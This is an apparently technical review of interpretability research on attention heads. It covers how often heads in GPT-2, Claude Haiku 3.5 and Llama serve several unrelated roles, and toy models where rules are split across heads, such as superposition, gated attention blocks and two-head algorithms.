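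When Luger and colleagues examined one of these heads on general text, none of the examples with the strongest attention was a multiple-choice question. The head was also active in a function that classified sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. Under PCA, its queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud. PCA can miss separate jobs, so this result could not show whether the head had one job or several, and they then examined the weights.

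Researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up in a similar direction. The closest ones also marked content as relevant, but in other kinds of text. These features are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, so the head maps them to similar directions and then hardly distinguishes them. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

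This is better evidence than the plots because it concerns what the head can distinguish, but it is incomplete. Luger and colleagues checked only a handful of features, and the query feature for multiple choice never occurs together with the key feature for sentiment. A model could give two unrelated jobs nearly the same key direction with little harm to its predictions if the jobs never occurred in the same text. The head copies in every case, which makes a single job more likely, and that remains Luger and colleagues' best guess.

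Kamath and colleagues describe "concordance heads", which have a similarly broad role. These heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" when the model judges whether a banana is yellow, and from "23" to "5" when it checks whether 18 + 5 = 23. On Kamath and colleagues' preliminary account, the heads apply one rule in both cases, attending where the two tokens are compatible. They would look polysemantic if classified by topic, because fruit and arithmetic seem unrelated.

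### A head with only part of its behaviour explained

A third head in Haiku attends mostly between places, people and sports teams, and fits neither description well. The pattern made little sense at first. In one text, the head attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", although he is best known for playing for the Nets.

Luger and colleagues suspected that the head avoids things that belong together. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and then said they were all in a certain country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others. They call this same-set suppression.

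With the average across countries and cities subtracted, a country's query had a mean cosine of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and about 0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a cosine of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign.

The softmax then does the rest. Suppose, for illustration, that the score is ten times the cosine, so the four domestic cities score −4.7 and the foreign one 0.1. The foreign city gets this share of the attention paid to the five:

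$$\frac{e^{0.1}}{e^{0.1} + 4e^{-4.7}} = \frac{1.105}{1.141} \approx 0.97$$

The head only has to give low scores to the cities that match. The remaining city then has the highest score, so the head does not need to detect that it is out of place.

The head behaves much less consistently on natural text. Some of its strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others show attention between places in the same region with no odd one out. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a". This was puzzling because the tokens alone didn't show the link. An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written Zambian features at the position of "a".

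Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names. Attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with its capital, Lusaka, as same-set suppression predicts. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above the value for Zambia but far below 0.87, so something besides suppression must explain why Ivory Coast attends so strongly. Luger and colleagues think they have found part of what the head does with places. It is unknown whether the rest is a broader version of the same job or a different job.

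### Splitting a head into its jobs

Luger and colleagues propose a stricter test of polysemanticity, which they pose as an open problem. For the line-width head, a researcher would look for the weights of three new heads, each of which carries out one behaviour, and check that their outputs add up to the original:

$$h(x)_i \approx h_{\text{years}}(x)_i + h_{\text{words}}(x)_i + h_{\text{newlines}}(x)_i$$

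Both requirements are necessary. Three copies of the original head at one-third strength would satisfy the equation without separating its jobs. Three heads that each do one job but don't add up to the original would leave out part of what it does. Unlike PCA, this test would cover the whole computation, from the attention scores to the output.

The softmax makes such a split harder than dividing a matrix into parts. On a newline, for example, the head for years isn't needed, so it must put its attention on a sink and write almost nothing. The sink is important in existing heads too. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that, at the layers tested, spreading a head's sink attention evenly over the last 64 tokens did more damage than removing the head.

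Splitting the head also stops its jobs from competing for attention. Suppose the original head scores 10 on one job's target, 9.15 on another's, and 6 on the sink. It then gives the two targets about 0.69 and 0.30 of its attention. Two separate heads with the same scores and their own sinks would give their targets 0.98 and 0.96, so their combined output would be almost twice as strong. The line-width head should largely avoid this problem because its jobs rarely arise for the same query, but head 1.4, with its mixed rows, would be a much harder case.

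Passing the test would show that the jobs are separable, which is weaker than showing that they are unrelated. A researcher could probably divide a pure copying head into one head that copies names and another that copies everything else, and the two together might reproduce the original well. Ruling out such splits would require some preference for fewer parts. Luger and colleagues expect a good decomposition to divide the line-width head into three features and to leave the answer-selection head as one.

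No one appears to have published a split of this kind by December 2026. The closest precedent, *Beyond Components* (2025), predates the proposal. It uses singular value decomposition to write the weight matrices of GPT-2's heads as sums of simple terms with perpendicular directions. It then trains a mask that switches off as many terms as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. Only a few terms mattered for tasks such as choosing the right name or pronoun.

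That result falls short of the test in two ways. Each head keeps a single softmax and a single attention pattern, because the method is designed to avoid a second set of query-key matches that would interfere with the first. The tasks are also narrow, so the terms may be steps in one job instead of unrelated jobs from different contexts. The perpendicular directions aren't evidence of unrelated jobs either, since singular value decomposition gives perpendicular directions for any matrix.

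More recently, Bushnaq and colleagues divided attention weights into parts that usually span several heads, a different aim from splitting one head into its jobs. Candidates for the test are now easier to find, because in June 2026 Lin and Chanin announced public pages for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models (*HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). The pages were built with the tool that Luger and colleagues used to find the line-width head's other two jobs.

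## How common are heads with several roles?

Researchers usually pick a head for close study because it does something interesting, so individual cases are a poor guide to how common polysemantic heads are. The main estimate comes from *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, and estimated that at least 90% have several unrelated roles. That figure depends heavily on how they sampled each head's behaviour and what they counted as unrelated.

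### How the census worked

The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on the layer's head outputs, joined into a single vector before the matrix $W_O$ maps it into the residual stream. Each head supplies 64 of the vector's 768 numbers. Each learned feature $i$ has a unit-length direction $d_i$ in this joined space. A feature can draw on several heads because the autoencoder is trained on the whole layer, and each head's contribution stays in its own block of coordinates because the input is taken before $W_O$.

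To check the dictionaries, the researchers replaced a layer's real output with the dictionary's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a scale where deleting the layer's output scores 0% and a perfect copy scores 100%, the 12 layers scored between 76% and 99%. L0 was between 3 and 21. The researchers also read 30 random features per layer and could interpret about 80% of them.

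They then assigned features to heads. They cut each direction $d_i$ into 12 slices, one per head, and gave head $k$ the share

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For example, if a feature's slice has length 0.8 in one head, 0.6 in another, and zero in the rest, the two heads get shares of 0.57 and 0.43. For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the largest shares and examined them by hand, looking at the texts that activated each feature most, the earlier tokens it drew on, and the next tokens it promoted.

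In head 8.1, all ten features copied prepositions, such as "with" or "from", that had appeared earlier in the text. In head 6.9, all ten were induction features. Most heads were less uniform:

| The head's top ten features | Heads | Share of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| All related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.6% |
| Clearly in two groups | 4 | 2.8% |
| Anything else | 118 | 81.9% |

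The researchers call the first group plausibly monosemantic and the second mostly monosemantic. The headline figure includes every head outside the first group (130 of 144) as polysemantic, even the eight with only one or two odd features. Counting those eight as monosemantic would lower the estimate to 85%.

### Errors in both directions

The paper's abstract gives "at least 90%" and its main text "about 90%". "At least" would be right if the method could miss roles but never count extra ones, and it certainly can miss them. The layer 5 dictionary has more than 44,000 features, or several thousand per head. If a tenth of a head's features belonged to a second role, ten features chosen at random would include none of them with probability $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. The top ten features are not a random sample, so a dominant role could hide a second one even more easily. The researchers accept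 that ten related features are only weak evidence of a single role.

The ranking also ignores how often a feature is active. A rare feature that a head writes alone ranks above a common one that the head shares with others. Two unrelated features therefore suggest that a head can do two things, but the second may be too rare to matter much. The census tends to miss roles that a head performs together with other heads, because shared features rank low.

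Other errors would make the estimate too high. In head 5.10, all ten features recognised a type of context and promoted words that fit it. Krzyzanowski classed the head as polysemantic because some of the contexts were unrelated, but the researchers acknowledge that it might be a general "context" head. Krzyzanowski also spent little time on each head and set a high bar for calling one monosemantic. A second reader with a lower bar could have reached a noticeably different total.

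Sparse autoencoders make this judgement harder because they can split one broad behaviour into many narrow features. In earlier work on a two-layer model, the same researchers found 586 features that belonged mainly to a single induction head. Of these, 450 passed a test for induction, and there was typically a separate feature for each predicted token. A reader who knows about induction will recognise ten such features as doing one job, but may count ten jobs in a similar list if the common rule is unfamiliar.

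The risk is greatest for heads like the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5, whose uses are similar mainly in where the head attends. The GPT-2 autoencoders decompose only the heads' outputs, and Kissane and colleagues do not explain the QK circuits.

The researchers confirmed one polysemantic head without using autoencoders. The features of head 10.2 suggested that it both copied digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and completed web addresses. They wrote artificial prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Removing 10.2 reduced performance the most on both tasks. Their checks of other heads on ordinary text gave less clear results, partly because their first descriptions of the behaviours were too broad.

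He and colleagues later cited the census as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads. This is a different claim, because a head with two clear jobs is polysemantic but still interpretable. The researchers had also written a brief description of every head.

### Heads with one main job

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who works on interpretability, argued in an online discussion that most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, and that previous-token heads are an even clearer case. He based this on informal evidence from looking at how such heads behaved on many random pieces of text. He also warned that a head with a single job can seem to have several if that job is badly described.

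Olah expected the most important attentional features to each occupy a head almost alone, and less important ones to share heads. He thought a head with one strong role and a few weak ones was nearly as useful to researchers as a monosemantic head, because the weak roles would interfere only mildly with the circuit under study.

The census fits this view of induction heads fairly well, as head 6.9 shows. But in the two-layer model, the induction head with hundreds of features also helped complete code in ways other than induction. Narrow studies can be very misleading. Olah recalled that when he studied how language models do arithmetic using only arithmetic prompts, he saw clear patterns at once, but on ordinary text the components he had identified were often mainly doing something else.

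The most detailed case for a head with one main job also comes from GPT-2 Small. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) studies head 10.7, which earlier researchers had noticed because it made the right answer less likely on narrow tasks. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This one mechanism explains behaviour for which earlier studies had given such heads various names, including "negative name mover" and "anti-induction" heads.

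McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect on ordinary web text. To measure this, they removed everything the head did except copy suppression. At each position, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was most strongly predicting would come next. From that output, they kept only the part that lowered the logit of the attended token itself. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The score compares this change with the change from replacing the head's whole direct contribution to the prediction with its average:

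$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression}}}{D_{\text{head averaged out}}}$$

A score of 76.9% can overstate how much of the head's behavior is explained, because for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. The unexplained 23.1% therefore corresponds to a change about $\sqrt{0.231} \approx 0.48$ times as large as the change from averaging out the head. The score is closer to a share of variance than to a share of what the head does. It also covers only the head's direct effect on the prediction, although that direct effect accounts for most of the head's effect on the model's performance.

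The unexplained part isn't necessarily a second role. For example, if the head attends to "love" and also suppresses "loves", much of that suppression would count as unexplained in the test. The study gives good evidence that the head has one dominant role, but doesn't show that it is monosemantic.

This result is compatible with the census because McDougall and colleagues weight behaviours by how much they change the model's predictions, while the census counts distinct themes among ten features for each head. A head could get three-quarters of its effect from one role and still have several unrelated features among its ten. The census therefore supports the claim that GPT-2's heads rarely do only one thing more strongly than the claim that they lack a main role.

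### Labelling each direction in a head

Reading features by hand would take far too long in a model with thousands of heads. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, automate the work and allow each head several labels. They use singular value decomposition to write a head's attention score, before scaling, as a sum of separate matches:

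$$\sum_m \lambda_m\,(q_m \cdot x_i)(k_m \cdot x_j)$$

Here $q_m$ and $k_m$ are the query and key directions of match $m$, and $\lambda_m$ sets its strength. The same method decomposes the OV circuit. For every head in Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, a language model described the text that activated each of the three strongest query, key and value directions. Each description's score measured how well it predicted which other texts would activate the direction. A perfect score was 1, and random guessing scored 0.143.

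Calling head 11.25 a holiday head would describe only part of what it does. One query direction responded to festivals such as Christmas, and the paired key direction responded to months, holidays and seasonal events. These descriptions scored 0.96 and 1.00. Setting the strength of this match to zero weakened the head's attention from "pumpkin" to words such as "Halloween". Another query direction responded to phrases such as "from [place]", and its paired key direction responded to a mixture of "Inc", file extensions and place abbreviations such as "NY". These descriptions scored 0.85 and 0.67.

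The labels alone are weak evidence that the jobs are separate. Many directions scored zero, and Cho and colleagues warn that automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves that such directions line up with a model's features under certain conditions, and finds signs of this alignment in GPT-2 and Pythia. But the directions are always perpendicular to each other, so several features can each line up with a different direction only if the features are nearly perpendicular too.

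Even a single term can represent two kinds of match, because it adds to the score when its two dot products are both positive or both negative. A head could therefore use one sign for holidays and the other for something unrelated. Cho and colleagues label some directions with a minus sign for this reason, and they accept that one direction may still mix several features.

### Does polysemanticity rise with model size?

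Kadem and Zheng state that polysemanticity appears to increase with scale because larger models pack more functions into each head. They give no data for this, and the best available comparison is weak evidence for the opposite.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested heads in six models for 20 relations, such as country to capital, word to first letter, and English to French. They passed each token through a head's OV circuit and checked which tokens the output promoted. A head counted as implementing a relation if the right answer was among the tokens it promoted most for at least 15% of test pairs. The relations fell into four categories: algorithmic, factual, linguistic and translation. Among heads with at least one relation, the share with relations from more than one category was as follows:

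| Model | Parameters | Heads with several categories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 38% |
| Phi-2 | 2.7 billion | 29% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 6.9 billion | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 billion | 11% |
| Pythia 12B | 12 billion | 20% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70 billion | 11% |

Elhelo and Geva conclude that the share generally falls as models grow. They treat Llama-3.1 8B as an exception, perhaps because groups of heads in Llama-3.1 share their keys and values. But the table contains only two comparisons within a family, and the share stays the same in both. It is 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama models, even though the larger Llama has nearly nine times as many parameters. The whole trend comes from comparisons between families, which also differ in training data, vocabulary and design.

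The measure is also a rough proxy for polysemanticity. It covers only 20 relations, so a large model's heads could have many other roles that it would miss. It ignores the QK circuit and can't detect behaviours that don't map one token to another. Its categories might not match a head's roles, since one role could involve relations from different categories, and relations in the same category could be unrelated.

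Elhelo and Geva also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for patterns in the tokens that each head affected most. It described a pattern for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, with higher rates in the middle and upper layers. This is closer to the question that He and colleagues used the census to answer, and the result is much less pessimistic. When people checked its answers, GPT-4o was right in 80% of cases about whether a pattern existed.

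*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares heads that help determine the meaning of ambiguous words in models with 14 million and 410 million parameters. In the larger model, these heads worked more reliably when the researchers changed a word's position or part of speech. The researchers speculate that a larger model has room for heads with more general functions. Removing these heads did about 30 times less damage in the larger model, perhaps because its many other heads had overlapping functions. Neither explanation implies that each head in the larger model has more unrelated functions.

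A fair test would apply the same method to several sizes of one model family, using ordinary text and weighting each job by its effect on predictions. The public pages that Lin and Chanin announced could supply examples for this, but someone would still have to decide which behaviours count as the same job.

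## Did the first toy models show superposition or an ordinary two-head algorithm?

The idea that each head has one job also fails if a single job is spread across several heads. Anthropic built an early toy model of this in May 2023 and called it attention superposition. Two months later, its researchers found a simple two-head algorithm for the same kind of task and were no longer sure that the model showed superposition. Later toy models have raised the same doubt, because a network that appears to hold more rules than it has heads may be running an algorithm with fewer parts than there are rules.

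### More rules than heads

The researchers trained small one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. They focused on OV-incoherent rules. For example, if 0 came earlier, 4 should follow a 1 and 5 should follow a 2.

A single head can't implement both rules. If it attends to 0, its output is the same whether the current token is 1 or 2. If it attends to the current token, its output can differ between 1 and 2, but it will predict 4 after every 1, even when there is no 0.

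Dividing its attention doesn't help the head either. Let $d(t)$ be the amount by which the OV circuit favours 4 over 5 per unit of attention to token $t$. Without a 0 in the context, the head should favour neither, so a context of only 1s requires $d(1) = 0$. Adding any other nonzero token $t$ requires $d(t) = 0$ too, because softmax weights are never exactly zero. Only $d(0)$ can be nonzero. When 0 is present with attention weight $A$, the head therefore favours 4 over 5 by $A\,d(0)$, which has the same sign whether the current token is 1 or 2.

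When there were more incompatible rules than heads, Anthropic's trained models spread each rule over at least two heads. The researchers concluded that studying one head in isolation could be misleading. They diagrammed where each head attended and what it output, but the diagrams soon became too complex to read, and the researchers did not yet know what algorithm the models were using.

*Gated Attention Blocks*, a later project by Chris Mathwin and colleagues, describes one way in which two heads could share three rules. Suppose that 6 should follow a 3 if 0 came earlier. Head A attends to 0 from 1 and 3, and head B attends to 0 from 2 and 3. In all other cases they attend to a start marker and write nothing. With illustrative numbers, the logits are:

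| Current token, with 0 earlier | Heads that attend to 0 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | −10 | 7 |
| 2 | B | −10 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | A and B | 0 | 0 | 14 |

No head is dedicated to the third rule. It works because the two heads' outputs for 4 and 5 cancel while their outputs for 6 add up. Without head B, the model would predict 4 after a 3. This arrangement would be superposition in the strict sense.

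### The two-head algorithm

In July 2023, Anthropic reported that a simpler model with two heads could solve the task differently. Head 0 always attends to the current token and raises the logit of its completion, as if 0 had come earlier. Head 1 attends to 0 if it is present and writes nothing. If 0 is absent, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of head 0's output. Taking 10 as the size of each output gives:

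| Context | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 present, current token 1 | +10 on 4 | nothing | +10 on 4 |
| 0 present, current token 2 | +10 on 5 | nothing | +10 on 5 |
| 0 absent, current token 1 | +10 on 4 | −10 on 4 | 0 |
| 0 absent, current token 2 | +10 on 5 | −10 on 5 | 0 |

If there are 12 possible next tokens, a logit of 10 gives the correct token a probability of 0.9995. When 0 is absent, all 12 are equally likely, which is the correct output.

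The softmax can implement this condition almost perfectly. Suppose both heads give the current token a score of 10 and every other token a score of 0, except that head 1 gives token 0 a score of 20. If the sequence contains no 0, the two attention patterns are identical, so the outputs cancel exactly. If it does contain a 0, head 1 puts only about 0.00005 of its attention on the current token.

Adding a rule, such as 6 after a 3, takes one more entry in head 0's output table and its negative in head 1's. Two heads can therefore handle many of these rules with zero loss. The heads' width limits how many, since a head needs about as many dimensions as there are rules to keep all the completions fully separate.

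The effect of removing a head from this model depends on the prompt. On prompts that contain both 0 and 1, removing head 0 destroys the prediction, while removing head 1 changes nothing. On prompts with a 1 and no 0, removing head 1 makes the model assign almost all the probability to 4, although all 12 tokens are equally likely, and its average loss rises from 2.5 to 9.2. A researcher who tested only the first kind of prompt could easily attribute the whole rule to head 0 by mistake.

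Anthropic found that trained models divided the skip-trigrams between the heads rather than separating the two roles this cleanly. The models could do this by swapping the roles from rule to rule, so that head 0 supplies the completion for 1 and head 1 supplies the completion for 2. The totals would be the same, and the loss depends only on the totals.

*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) reports similar freedom in how heads divide the computation in toy transformers that must track several independent factors, where the right computation is known in advance. Some heads specialise in one factor, some combine to handle one factor, and some contribute to several. The task constrains only the sum of the heads' outputs, so a single head can look uninterpretable even when the layer performs a precise computation.

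Whether the example counts as superposition depends on what the features are. If each rule is a feature, the two heads hold 20 features in superposition. If the features are "predict this token's completion" and "cancel that prediction unless 0 is present", there are only two features for two heads.

In the correction, the researchers worked out the algorithm of the simpler model, not of the one they had described in May. This shows that the task does not require superposition, but the original model might still have used something like Mathwin's scheme.

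### A path that bypasses the heads

Head 0 never needs information from another position, so it might be unnecessary in an ordinary transformer. The residual stream carries the current token's embedding directly to the output, and this direct path can learn predictions that depend on the current token alone. Elhage and colleagues found that this path often helps to represent common pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A trained direct path could add 10 to the logit of 4 after every 1. The model could then follow all the rules with a single head doing head 1's job.

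Anthropic's toy model probably didn't have this option. Its embeddings and unembeddings were "trivial", which presumably means each token had its own fixed coordinate at the input and the output. If so, the direct path could only raise the current token's logit, so it could not map a 1 to a 4.

So the toy model needs a second head partly because of how it was designed. In a language model with trained embeddings, the direct path or an MLP could supply the completion, and a researcher comparing heads would find only the head that cancels it.

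### One layer of attention is not a table of skip-trigrams

The May analysis treated skip-trigrams as the basic parts of a one-layer model, following Elhage and colleagues, who had described such models as a combination of token pairs and skip-trigrams. That description is inexact because the softmax makes each earlier token's contribution to the logits depend on the other tokens, since more attention to one means less for the rest. Elhage and colleagues mentioned this dependence in a footnote but did not pursue it. Head 1 relies on it, because attention to 0 stops the head from cancelling the prediction.

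A puzzle with four strings shows how much difference this makes. The strings are ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and the model must predict the last letter from the first three. The third letter is always Q, so a table of skip-trigrams can only give each earlier letter a fixed contribution in favour of T over F. If these contributions are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, the four strings require

$$a + c > 0, \qquad b + d > 0, \qquad a + d < 0, \qquad b + c < 0.$$

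Adding the first two conditions gives $a+b+c+d > 0$, and adding the last two gives $a+b+c+d < 0$, so no table of skip-trigrams can solve the puzzle.

Two heads in one layer can solve the task. If B is present, the first head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to C and writes T, or attends to D and writes F. If A is present, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to C and writes F, or attends to D and writes T. In every string, one head writes nothing and the other writes the right answer.

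Chris Olah accepted a counterexample of this kind but still found skip-trigrams useful, as long as researchers think of them as competing for attention. He compared them to proteins, where one that binds strongly can block another. On this view, the table is still a starting point but no longer determines the output by itself. In an informal test, participants in REMIX, an interpretability programme, found that skip-trigrams and token pairs described a one-layer language model "somewhat but not excellently".

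The number of skip-trigrams in a task is therefore a poor measure of how many heads the task needs.

### Two heads with reversed orders

Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe looked for a different reason for heads to share work. In Anthropic's task, the right output depends on the current token. In the task they used in *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, the current token is always 0 when there is something to predict, and the right output depends on two earlier tokens together.

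The model reads whole numbers from 0 to 11. In the sequences that matter, exactly two of the earlier tokens are between 1 and 4, and they may be the same. Each of the ten pairs has its own arbitrary completion. For example, a 1 and a 4 in either order are followed by 3, and two 3s are followed by 7. The remaining sequences are noise. Greenspan and Wynroe trained a one-layer model with two heads of five dimensions each, and it solved the task perfectly.

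Each head attended almost entirely to one of the two tokens, chosen by a strict order. One head attended to a 2 if there was one, otherwise to a 3, then a 4, then a 1. The other head used the reverse order, so when the two tokens differed, the heads attended to different ones.

The order also provides information about the token that a head doesn't attend to. If the first head attends to a 4, there can't be a 2 or a 3 in the context, so the pair must be 4 and 4 or 4 and 1. The head can raise the logits of those two completions and leave out the rest. In an idealised version, each head raises the following pairs:

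| Attended token | Head with order 2, 3, 4, 1 | Head with order 1, 4, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1 | 1–1, 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 |
| 2 | 2–2, 2–3, 2–4, 1–2 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 3–3, 3–4, 1–3 | 3–3, 2–3 |
| 4 | 4–4, 1–4 | 4–4, 3–4, 2–4 |

Given a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to the 3 and the second to the 4. 3–4 is the only pair whose logit they both raise. If each head adds 5 to the logit of every pair on its list, the right completion has a logit of 10, four wrong ones have 5, and the rest have 0. With 12 possible outputs, the right one gets a probability of 0.97.

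The same method works for all ten pairs. One head finds whichever of the pair's tokens comes first in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other finds whichever comes last. Together, these identify the pair. Hsu and Xu studied a similar task, in which a layer must find both the smallest and the largest number in a list.

Greenspan and Wynroe described this as computation in superposition. They suggested that language models might use reversed orders to make sure some head attends to each important token. They proposed searching for pairs of heads with this relationship, but their post gives no example from a language model.

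### When one head is enough

One head can do the whole task if it has at least four dimensions, which is a problem for this interpretation. The head can attend equally to both tokens, with each token adding to the scores of the pairs that contain it. A commenter on the post worked out suitable weights, in which each token adds 3 to the score of its own double, such as 1–1, and 2 to the score of each pair that combines it with another token.

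For a 1 and a 2, with half the attention on each, the pair 1–2 gets a logit of 2. The doubles 1–1 and 2–2 get 1.5, and the other pairs containing either token get 1. For two 1s, the pair 1–1 gets 3 and the next-highest pairs get 2. The right answer always has the highest logit, and larger weights widen the gap as much as necessary. Four dimensions are enough because the head only has to distinguish four tokens.

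Each head in the trained model had five dimensions, enough for the entire task, so a shortage of heads can't explain why the model used both. The commenter suggested that the two heads might be cancelling each other's errors, since a head with five dimensions can't write ten completions without some noise.

The commenter also warned that an apparent excess of circuits, in this model and in Anthropic's, may only be an algorithm that researchers haven't recognised. Spreading one computation over several parts to reduce error differs from superposition and is usually easier to analyse.

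One of the post's two authors replied and largely agreed that distribution and interference don't amount to superposition. The author still found the reversed orders interesting, and pointed out that two heads with one dimension each could also solve the task. Those heads can't use the four-dimensional shortcut, so they are a better candidate for superposition.

Researchers made a similar correction for neurons. One toy model seemed to compute 100 separate functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the model's unexpectedly low loss to an accidental mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The model's advantage in loss grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it.

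### Giving each rule its own head

If several heads share a rule, researchers could try to train a replacement layer in which they don't. *Gated Attention Blocks* does this for Anthropic's task. The replacement has twice as many heads as the original, and training pushes its output towards that of the original layer. Each head also has a gate between its QK and OV circuits:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\, A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad g_{ij} = \min\bigl(1, \max(0,\, a_i b_j)\bigr)$$

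The head computes the number $a_i$ from the residual stream at the query position and $b_j$ from the stream at the key position. A gate of 0 blocks all information between the two positions, and a gate of 1 leaves the head's usual attention weight unchanged.

A penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates for the same two positions. It raises each head's gate to the power 0.6, adds the results, and raises the sum to the power 1/0.6. The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate, 1.59 for two half-open gates, and 3.17 for two fully open gates. For the same total gate opening, it is therefore lowest when only one head's gate is open. Mathwin and colleagues also fixed the size of the value and output weights, so that training couldn't shrink the gates and enlarge the outputs to compensate.

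They tested the method on trained models with three rules in two heads, four in three, and five in four. In the four-head model, four rules each had their own head. The fifth, which predicts 9 after a 4 if 0 came earlier, needed all four heads. In the eight-head replacement, one head could complete that rule even after the researchers removed any combination of the others. The method succeeded on all three trained models and on models whose weights Mathwin and colleagues had set by hand to imitate the sharing scheme described above.

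This doesn't show that the original models were in superposition. A layer with at least as many heads as rules can always give each rule its own head, whatever algorithm the original uses, and the replacement only has to match the original's output. Mathwin and colleagues did not work out how their trained models shared rules, though they noticed that heads did not seem to give the shared token their full attention, which the simple scheme would require. They also did not systematically compare the method with an ordinary layer that had extra heads, or with a gated layer that had no penalty, so it is uncertain how much the gates contribute.

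The test they used to assign rules to heads can also miss what some heads do, because it only checks whether the right completion still has the highest logit when the rule applies. A head that only cancels predictions when 0 is absent, like head 1 in Anthropic's algorithm, would look inactive. Several heads in the replacement appeared to do nothing, and the researchers did not check whether they contributed in some other way.

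The penalty also applies only when heads use the same query and key positions. Greenspan and Wynroe's heads usually attend to different tokens, so it might not change them. A commenter described another case the penalty would miss, in which three behaviours each need to copy more information than one head can carry. Three heads could handle them in overlapping pairs, or six could handle them in separate pairs. The penalty is the same either way because each behaviour opens two gates.

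Applying the method to a language model would be even harder. In the toy models, the researchers knew the rules and could tell how many heads the replacement needed. They also chose the penalty's strength separately for each model. If the penalty was too strong, the replacement learned no rules, and if it was too weak, the heads still shared them.

### Later two-head solutions

More recent toy models also divide one algorithm between two heads. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a symbolic version of "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Each sequence contains two names, then repeats one, and the model must predict the other. The six names used give 60 possible sequences.

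A one-layer model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. This may be because a head that copies names and attends only by position can't favor the correct name in both cases. Such a head puts weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ on the opening names and $a_3$ on the later repeat of one of them. If the first name is repeated, the second must score higher, so $a_2 > a_1 + a_3$. If the second is repeated, the first must score higher, so $a_1 > a_2 + a_3$. Together these imply that $a_3$ is negative, but softmax weights are always positive.

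With two heads, and the same total number of dimensions, the model was always right. One head attended to the two opening names and wrote something close to their sum. The other mostly wrote the difference between the right name and the wrong one. In the ideal case, adding these outputs gives

$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}.$$

The trained heads were less tidy, and the second head's output also contained some of the sum. Adhikari compares the result to Shlegeris's argument that one-layer attention can represent more than skip-trigrams. The four-string puzzle shows the same limitation of skip-trigrams. The task is easier than its natural-language counterpart because the repeated name is always in the same position. But it is a clear case of distributed behaviour without superposition, since two heads with complementary roles perform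 one task.

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* describes another such pair. Its one-layer model receives examples $(x_\ell, y_\ell)$ of a linear relationship and predicts $y$ for a new input $x_q$. With two heads and one task, the heads learn to produce outputs with opposite signs. The positive head attends more to examples similar to $x_q$, and the negative head attends more to dissimilar ones.

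Both heads attend only slightly unevenly. If $\omega$ is the small strength of this preference and there are $L$ examples, their attention weights are approximately

$$A^{\pm}_\ell \approx \frac{1}{L}\Bigl(1 \pm \omega\,(x_\ell - \bar{x}) \cdot x_q\Bigr)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average input. Subtracting one head's output from the other's removes the constant part, which would otherwise add the average of all the $y$ values to the prediction. What remains is proportional to $\sum_\ell y_\ell\,(x_\ell - \bar{x}) \cdot x_q$, roughly one step of gradient descent on the examples. The pair predicts better than any single head, and neither head's output makes much sense without the other's.

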